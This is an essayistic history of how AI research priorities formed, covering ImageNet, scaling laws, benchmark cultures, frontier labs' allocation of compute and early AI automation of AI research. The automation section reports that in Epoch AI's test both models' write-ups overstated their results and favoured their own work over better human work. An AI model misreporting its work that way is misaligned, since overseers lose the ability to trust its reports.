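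The contest drew only a few dozen teams. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied a much larger group of 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They followed their work at the same conferences until 2022. For each year, they compared a researcher's new papers with earlier ones, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. This gave a persistence score from 0 to 100, where a high score meant the person was still doing similar work. They measured impact by how a paper's citations ranked among papers from the same conference and year.

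Before 2013, persistence had no clear link with impact. From 2013 on, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a citation ranking about 1.8 places lower out of 100. Although contestants changed their methods within a year, researchers who carried on as before ranked almost no lower in citations from 2013 to 2015. The gap then grew, reaching about 2.8 places by 2022.

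Most researchers made a moderate change of direction. Those who had been publishing a lot or worked in long-standing teams tended to stay closer to their earlier work, perhaps because they could still publish papers from it.

These effects are modest, and the full model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in impact. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent one in each pair did only about one place worse on average, which could easily be chance. The persistence score also measures how far researchers moved from their own past work, so someone who switched from one old method to another would count as having adapted. Hinton's allies had less need to move because they were already working on neural networks.

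In 2013, LeCun, Bengio and others also founded a conference for the new work, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its reviewers were unlikely to reject a paper for using a neural network. Within a few years it ranked with the two older conferences, whose topics had meanwhile become steadily more like its own. Researchers can found a conference without having authority over anyone, although it helps if they are already well known.

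### Better, or lucky in its chips, or lucky in its test?

Neural networks clearly performed better in the ImageNet contest, but the method alone doesn't explain the turn. AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet, and its successors cut the error by a further factor of seven in five years. But LeCun's similar network had existed since 1989 without winning over the field. Koch and Peterson argue that all the main families of methods were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the 1990s and 2000s.

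Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the field turned to neural networks because of graphics chips. She defines a hardware lottery as when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is superior to the alternatives. An ordinary processor works through instructions largely one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many small calculations that could run at the same time. Graphics chips are built to run such calculations simultaneously, because drawing moving images requires it.

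Researchers had seen the need for such hardware by the early 1980s. A few companies and laboratories built parallel machines, but too few customers would pay for them, and the maker of the best-known one, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA money ran out. Video games later created a mass market for parallel hardware, which neural networks could not have done. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and that a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

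Hooker's account fits AlexNet well. Its builders wrote that its size was limited mainly by the memory on their GPUs and the time they were willing to wait. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available." But the other contestants could have bought the same GPUs. Koch and Peterson answer that the rival methods could not make as much use of them. Neural networks were lucky that chips designed for other purposes suited them, but a method that keeps improving as computers get faster also has an advantage that was likely to show sooner or later. Hooker admits that it is hard to know which ideas would have succeeded on different hardware.

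Her evidence for what happened next is stronger. Once neural networks became dominant, companies designed chips for them, and a new idea now has to run well on those chips. Capsule networks, an alternative design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized ones.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method will be seen as the best only if it suits the tests its field happens to have adopted. They re-ranked about 55 language models using their scores on only some of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. When they compared the top three or top five models, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed.

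Those models were close rivals with broadly similar designs, so a small change could reorder them. AlexNet led by almost ten points and across nearly every category, so different categories would be unlikely to remove its lead. If luck helped AlexNet, it was more likely in the size of the dataset. Neural networks gain more from extra data than most other methods, and ImageNet offered far more data than PASCAL VOC. If the field had stayed with the smaller contest, the advantage of neural networks would probably have been less obvious.

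But Dotan and Milli also report that a team under Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Switzerland, won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Those wins did not lead to a rush to adopt the method. ImageNet seems to have mattered less because it enabled a neural network to win than because its size persuaded other people that a method which succeeded there would succeed elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students on Hinton's ImageNet team, later said it had been clear that doing really well on ImageNet meant you could solve image recognition.

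### The values in a measure of progress

Dotan and Milli argue that judging one kind of model better than another involves values. A contest can't settle the question by itself, they say, because people who favour different kinds of model also disagree about what to measure. Treating ImageNet as decisive meant accepting that researchers should judge methods by accuracy and compare them with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which neural networks do best.

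The choice has consequences outside research. Expensive hardware favours rich companies and countries, and makes everyone else depend on them. Heavy computing uses a lot of energy. Large datasets threaten privacy when they describe people. Anyone concerned mainly with one of these problems could have called for a different test, such as accuracy for a given amount of data. Koch and Peterson describe how machine learning researchers used to plot a method's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from, which gave them a reason to develop methods that needed fewer. Tables that list only the best scores have largely replaced those plots.

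Dotan and Milli make a good case that judging models by accuracy was a choice, but they are less convincing about who made it. The contestants in 2013 were trying to win, and no meeting weighed accuracy against energy or privacy. It also doesn't follow that another measure would have served people better, since accuracy matters a lot to anyone who relies on the result, such as a patient whose scan a program is checking.

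### Did benchmarks produce a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson go further and claim that benchmarking led machine learning into a monoculture. They estimated how often researchers published on each of the main methods from 1993 to 2018. For most of that time the leading method kept changing. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, followed by support vector machines and then by more flexible Bayesian models. In 2013 work on neural networks surged while work on the other methods stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

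They explain this partly through careers. If a paper needs a record score to get into a good conference, the safest plan is to make a small change to the model that holds the current record. An anonymous scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. Theory also lost influence. At NeurIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award for older work with a speech that compared the new methods to alchemy. LeCun replied angrily that sticking to methods because there was a theory for them, even when others worked better, was like looking for lost keys under the street light.

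Benchmarking can't have narrowed the field on its own, because by Koch and Peterson's own account, machine learning had shared tests for about 25 years before 2012 and stayed varied throughout. They accept that large datasets, graphics chips and corporate money were also necessary. Their later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, more carefully describes the relationship between benchmarks and neural networks as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled. The networks were also so opaque that reviewers found it harder to judge them in any other way, which made benchmark scores more important.

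Even so, publication counts can't show that the field converged too much. In Kitcher's model, a sensible planner would also move people to a method whose prospects had suddenly improved and leave only a few on the others. Neural networks also include designs that differ in important ways. Koch and Peterson themselves think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge. They present the case partly as a challenge to Polanyi's view, since a field that let outsiders set its tasks made very rapid progress.

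Neural networks, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had survived their worst years largely because some researchers kept working on them while other methods were winning, and CIFAR, one of their sponsors, allowed them to. The 2012 result then showed other researchers that they had been right to persist.

In a 2021 study with other colleagues, which Koch and Peterson cite, Koch found that about a dozen institutions, mostly elite universities and large companies, had created the datasets that accounted for half or more of all dataset use in machine learning. This concentration can arise innocently, as with ImageNet, which others used because it was free and good. But whoever makes a popular dataset decides which categories, languages and kinds of error count in tests, usually without meaning to decide this for thousands of other researchers.

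### The defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made perhaps the most interesting defence of benchmarks, because he accepts the usual complaints about them, including that they narrow research, invite gaming, spread bias and favour large companies. He argues that the field has nevertheless advanced mainly by competing on benchmarks, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them constantly, and the results held up even though, according to statistical theory, a test set should be locked away and used rarely.

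His best evidence is that the ranking of models tends to stay the same across datasets, even though a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Rankings on CIFAR-10's tiny images, which more than 15,000 papers have used, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

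This is strong evidence against the view that the winners after 2012 were merely good at ImageNet's particular pictures. It doesn't resolve Dotan and Milli's complaint, which was about ImageNet's size, because ImageNot copied that size. The ranking also compares only neural networks, so it doesn't show how other methods might have done with ten years of the same attention.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, help separate these claims. They argue that the measured scores of a set of models support an inference only together with certain assumptions. Inferring how a model will do on new images of the same kind mainly requires assuming that the test images are a large enough random sample and independent of the model. Inferring progress in image classification generally also requires assuming that ImageNet resembles other such tasks and that its scoring captures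 what people mean by classifying images. Hardt's rankings are fairly good evidence that ImageNet resembles other tasks, but they have little bearing on whether researchers should have been aiming for accuracy.

Hardt himself thinks that the old arrangement is breaking down for language models, which train on much of the internet. A high score may only mean that a model's training data included similar questions. Newer benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order at the top. The instability that Dehghani and colleagues found was in a benchmark of this kind, so their criticism conflicts less with Hardt's defence of the ImageNet years than it first appears to.

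In 2012, outsiders with two graphics cards could beat established researchers on a public test. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that as competitive models become more expensive, the prestige and citations that come with a top score go increasingly to well-funded laboratories. They point out that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and that neither OpenAI nor the test's makers disclosed this until OpenAI announced a model with an impressive score on it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight serve more to position a product in the market than to measure anything.

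Others want to change what counts as a good paper. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes that researchers start with an idea about how learning works, predict a pattern that real models should show if the idea is true, and test for it. A small laboratory could do this without beating anyone's record. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have conferences score papers in several ways, so that a very original paper could be accepted without a good result. They also want long-term funding and protected venues for work that current tests can't measure.

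Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks have "harvested more than [they have] planted," in reply to the objection that benchmarks have plainly succeeded. Neural networks could win the ImageNet competition in 2012 because people had worked on them for decades without much reward. They argue that this matters more now that researchers also want systems to be safe and understandable, because nobody has agreed on what a good score for those qualities would measure.

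The history of neural networks supports funding some unfashionable work. It is weaker evidence for how much to fund, or which work to choose, because people remember neural networks for having succeeded. A fair test of CIFAR's approach would also have to count the small programmes that supported other unpopular methods without success. Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the discoveries a field has missed, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter.

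## OpenAI's decision to scale language models, and the companies that followed

The team that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 expected its results to improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's three members, helped found OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its varied projects included teaching programs to play video games and a robotic hand to turn a cube. By 2020 OpenAI was focused mainly on training ever larger neural networks to predict the next word in a text. No funder had asked for this and no public contest rewarded it, but by 2023 most large AI companies were doing it too.

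### The bet on size

By 2018, OpenAI's managers had some evidence that more compute led to better AI. Amodei and Hernandez (2018), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that the training compute behind the largest AI projects had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. This didn't prove that compute caused the progress, since researchers with impressive results also find it easier to get expensive computers. But that June, a small OpenAI group under Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next word in several thousand unpublished books, adjusted it slightly for each of a dozen language tasks, and beat specialized systems on nine of them. GPT-2, which followed in February 2019, had more than ten times as many parameters as that network, 1.5 billion, and could write passable paragraphs on most subjects.

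Predicting words also suited a laboratory that hoped to make progress by spending money. Li's team had to pay people to label photographs, but text needs no labeling for this task because the correct answer is simply the next word.

*The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (Hao, 2020), reported from inside the company, describes research leaders who treated their projects as a portfolio of bets. The language team was betting that a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, while the robotics team was betting that intelligence needs a body. The managers of one company were spreading research across different approaches, as Kitcher wanted a whole field to do. A third team had been measuring how much existing methods would improve with more data and compute. According to Hao, OpenAI kept those results secret for about six months because it saw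 them as its main competitive advantage. OpenAI had disbanded the robotics team by 2021.

OpenAI raised money before the results were public. In March 2019 it set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The results probably confirmed a decision that OpenAI's leaders were already making.

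### What the 2020 paper measured

In January 2020, OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues). The paper reported several scaling laws, which are consistent, measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data and training compute.

Their measure of error was the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability over many tokens:

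L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network that most language models use, with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The shape of the network hardly mattered: the team could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. Size mattered a lot, and so did the amount of data and compute. As long as none of the three ran short, the loss fell smoothly as the others grew. For a team that uses its compute, C, as efficiently as possible, they found

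L ∝ C^(−0.050).

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. These are small improvements for so much compute, but the relation held across eight orders of magnitude, and the team saw no sign of deviation at the upper end.

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already found that performance often improves predictably with scale. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) traces this finding to 2017 work by Hestness and colleagues. But OpenAI, not Baidu, reorganized itself around it.

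### Why a manager would want such a law

Suppose a team makes three small training runs, with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and ends with losses of 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38. On a chart with logarithmic scales the three points lie on a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast loss of 1.89 for a run with 10,000 units. Together, the small runs use about 1 per cent as much compute as the big one. The team's manager can show the forecast to whoever has to pay for the big run. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the early part of a run can be used to predict roughly how it will end, so the team can notice if the big run is going wrong and stop it early.

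Researchers can also use the scaling law to estimate how much compute a better design would save. A change that lowers the loss by 2 per cent at every scale has the same effect as using about 50 per cent more compute, because 0.98^(−20) is about 1.5. With that change, a team could match the loss of a $100 million run for about $67 million. Engineers who disagree about two designs can train small models with each and compare how the loss falls as compute increases.

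OpenAI came to rely on such forecasts. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A researcher proposing a new kind of network or robot can't offer a similar forecast. In Kitcher's model, a planner needs to know how each method's chance of success rises with effort. The 2020 law gave managers something like this information for only one method. Even a manager who thought two methods equally promising would find it easier to get $100 million for the one with a forecast.

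But the forecast has limits. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must flatten out eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and includes a floor, L∞, that no amount of compute can remove:

L = L∞ + aC^(−α).

If half of a loss of 3.00 were a floor that more compute could not reduce, and the exponent of 0.05 applied only to the rest, ten times the compute would cut the total by about 5 per cent instead of 11. The loss is also a poor guide to which abilities a model will have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

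### GPT-3, and a mistake that several companies shared

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that its loss stayed close to the forecast trend, and that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. The forecast had made the project a reasonable risk, but it was this ability that impressed other companies.

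Several companies soon built their own large language models. In 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs trained a model with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind one with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia one with 530 billion. The models grew, but each team trained on roughly as much text as OpenAI had used, about 300 billion tokens. This was consistent with the 2020 paper, which had advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model and stopping its training early.

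OpenAI's advice on how to balance model size and data was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used as much compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model but had only 70 billion parameters and was trained on over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on almost every task. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier error partly to OpenAI's failure to adjust its training schedules to the length of each run.

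| Increase in compute | Loss under the 2020 law, relative to the start | Increase in model size, 2020 advice | Increase in model size, 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.89 | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 29 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 155 times | 32 times |

Companies with separate budgets and staff made the same expensive mistake because they were all learning from one published result. They were able to correct it because DeepMind published its results too.

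### After ChatGPT

Until late 2022, a large company could treat language models as one research topic among many. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of its model that anyone could talk to. Three weeks later, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's managers had declared an emergency and reassigned teams to respond.

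In April 2023, Google merged its two large AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which had separate leaders and plans. It gave the new Google DeepMind a first project, a series of large general models later named Gemini. Meta gathered staff from across the company into a new generative AI group in February 2023, and reorganized again around "superintelligence" in 2025. The method spread partly because some of the people who had worked on OpenAI's scaling research, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, took it with them when they left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

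The reorganizations left fewer people able to choose a different research direction. While Google had two laboratories, one could pursue an idea that the other thought hopeless. After the merger, both answered to one chief executive with one main product to build. Kitcher's "local autocracy" was meant to let the head of a laboratory lead a group away from the majority, but here it brought whole laboratories into the majority.

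Rivals also began to hide their work from each other. Tiku and De Vynck (2023) reported in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that the company would publish papers only after it had turned the work into products. OpenAI left the size, data and training compute of GPT-4 out of its report on the model. Polanyi's helpers could coordinate because they all saw the puzzle, but since 2023 the companies with the most compute have shown each other their finished models and much less about how they made them. They can therefore copy a rival's direction more easily than they can learn from its failures.

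### How a lab divides its compute and staff

A frontier lab, a company laboratory that trains the most capable general models, has to divide its chips between serving customers, training the next large model and running experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. It estimated that about $5 billion of this went to research and development, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that $5 billion.

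Even the company best known for scaling spent most of its research compute on finding out what to scale. This follows fairly naturally from the scaling law. Each small experiment uses little compute, but there are thousands of them, and each success reduces the compute needed for every later large run. The estimate doesn't separate experiments that refine the current approach from work on quite different ones, so a lab could spend 80 per cent of its compute on experiments and still have almost no variety in its approaches.

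A few senior people at OpenAI decide how to allocate its chips. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the process as "pain and suffering" in a podcast interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025. The company's top executives set the split between products and research, and its chief scientist and head of research divided up the research share. Brockman said that a small team then moved chips between projects as they ended. OpenAI may have closed an entire line of work to free up computing power. The news aggregator gentic.news reported that the company halted Sora, its video generator, and gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney so that it could use the computing power for a new language model.

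Staff are harder to count, but their number has clearly grown a great deal. Ten people wrote the 2020 scaling paper, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists several hundred contributors. The chapters of The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with one of the company's researchers, refer to "vertical" teams, "horizontal" capabilities and a group called Post-training Frontiers. A researcher in such a structure has colleagues, computers and a clear goal, but is less free than a professor to decide that the goal is mistaken.

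### From larger models to more practice, and back

The 2020 scaling law concerned pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model in post-training. An important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. From 2024, labs used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

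In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), even though it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The record, which makes it possible to see how much each stage contributed, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen in training. Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and he would like developers to use loss as a common measure for safety standards.

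Pretraining loss barely changed for most of that time. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

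The loss then began to fall faster, although older scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, falls by about 14 per cent a year instead of 2.

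In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong explains the change of pace without a new discovery, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That fits the flat stretch in the curve well, though the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Even so, the priority clearly moved. Raschka had said in 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. A method can lose priority inside these companies for a couple of years and then regain it without any change in the evidence that more of it would help.

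### The survey that doubted scaling

Many researchers outside the labs doubted that scale would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce such a system.

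About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, and they had chosen to take part, so the figure may not represent the whole field, let alone the people who train the largest models. The question was also about a distant endpoint, not about whether scaling would keep producing better models.

AI models have kept improving. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before. This does not strictly refute the 76 per cent who doubted that scaling would produce general intelligence, because there is no general agreement that any system has reached it. They could also argue that reinforcement learning on this scale was a new approach, not a larger version of the old one. But reasoning models were already on sale when the panel published its report, and they are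 still large neural networks trained on text with a great deal of compute. Anyone who read the survey as a forecast that the approach would soon stall was wrong.

The survey is perhaps more useful as evidence about priorities. Three-quarters of a large group of researchers doubted that the approach would reach the goal several companies had set, but the companies kept increasing their spending on it. They did not need the field's agreement because they had their own computers and could hire people who agreed.

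### How labs pick their targets

A lab can use the loss as an internal target. The team behind GPT-4.5 insisted on treating it as a core measure, ahead of tests of particular tasks, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases. But the loss means nothing to customers, and companies kept it secret until recently. They use benchmarks for the public.

In its announcement of GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported scores of 94.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It also reported 46.2 per cent on the hard part of HealthBench, which OpenAI built, and compared the model with human experts on an internal test that outsiders could not run. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies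 highlighted in 139 releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were highlighted by only one company, and 38.5 per cent appeared in a single release. DARPA's teams had all taken the same test, with NIST as referee, whereas these companies mostly choose which tests to report after seeing their scores, or are at least free to.

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked why companies that sell access to their models kept reporting the same few general tests instead of ones that resembled their customers' work. They suggested that the more specific tests are hard to build, and that claims about general intelligence attract the press and investors. They gave the example of an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer, which a court made the airline pay. No general benchmark would have predicted that mistake,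 but the airline could have caught it by testing the chatbot against a list of its own rules.

Scores can also mislead when the test looks realistic. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified when written by recent AI agents. A lab that aims at the score may get code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject.

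Mathematics has become the most prominent target. It is hard and prestigious, and a computer can often check the answer, which also makes it convenient for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI, to be difficult enough to last as a benchmark. When its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, including the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the level saturated.

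By then, companies had moved on to famous open problems in mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

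A famous problem often matters because of the ideas people develop while working on it. If a company settles it with a machine-found proof that few people can follow, the field may lose a reason to develop those ideas. But mathematicians can still study the proof, and they can build on the result as soon as they know it is true. How much is lost probably depends on whether they still have the time and motive to do so.

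The companies' reasons for working on open problems have little to do with mathematics. Pachocki treats AI's advances in mathematics as a preview, and thinks AI could bring a similar burst of advances in the algorithms for training models as early as 2027. On that view, an open problem is a good test because its solution can't be in the training data, and solving it matters mainly as a sign of what the model will do elsewhere. The medallists and the companies are therefore largely arguing about different things. A company can have excellent reasons to choose a problem and still change what gets attention in a field it doesn't belong to, without paying the researchers there as DARPA did when it set goals for speech research.

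### Do AI systems choose research directions yet?

If Pachocki is right about training algorithms, AI systems might soon also influence what researchers work on. These systems already do a lot of the researchers' work. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's research notes that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

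Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested something closer to choosing a research direction. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

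In November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. The skills they lacked are close to those a person needs to decide which problem to work on next. Both tests used only a handful of tasks, and models have been improving quickly, so the results may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

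METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

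Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic may also have sped up because it got the benefit of reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, rather than because of AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that its author still updates, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has happened since.

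In both explanations, people choose what Anthropic studies, and AI helps them get further in each direction. That help can still affect what they choose. If AI doubles a team's output on tasks with a clear score but does little for vaguer ones, a manager who has to show results has a new reason to prefer the tasks with a score. Models would influence priorities more directly if labs used them to judge which ideas deserve compute. In Epoch AI's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

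## The move of researchers and computing power from universities to companies

Several academics who had brought neural networks back into favour soon went to work for companies. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his Toronto laboratory, and joined the company with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Yann LeCun became the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google's cloud business. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats Hinton's move as an early sign that the whole field was reorganizing. Several other studies have tried to measure the change, but their estimates of companies' share of machine learning research range from under a tenth to over nine-tenths, mostly because they count different things.

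### Papers, models and people

The share of papers at the leading AI conferences with at least one co-author from a company rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, a company, alone or with university partners, held the best score 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020.

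Papers and models diverged largely because of the cost of computing. In 2021, companies' image-classification models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Size is an imperfect guide to quality, since DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed a model four times as large, but universities were plainly short of machines. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics chips on the national research network grew 25-fold after 2013, and by the early 2020s the network could meet only a fifth of it. Public budgets were also small. US civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

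Companies still produce far more notable models than universities do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which are those Epoch AI considers state of the art, historically significant or highly cited. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies alone produced 87, universities alone produced one, and partnerships between the two produced five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 between them. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count. It also leaves out most of the work universities do, such as proofs and studies of why other people's models fail, because it includes only models.

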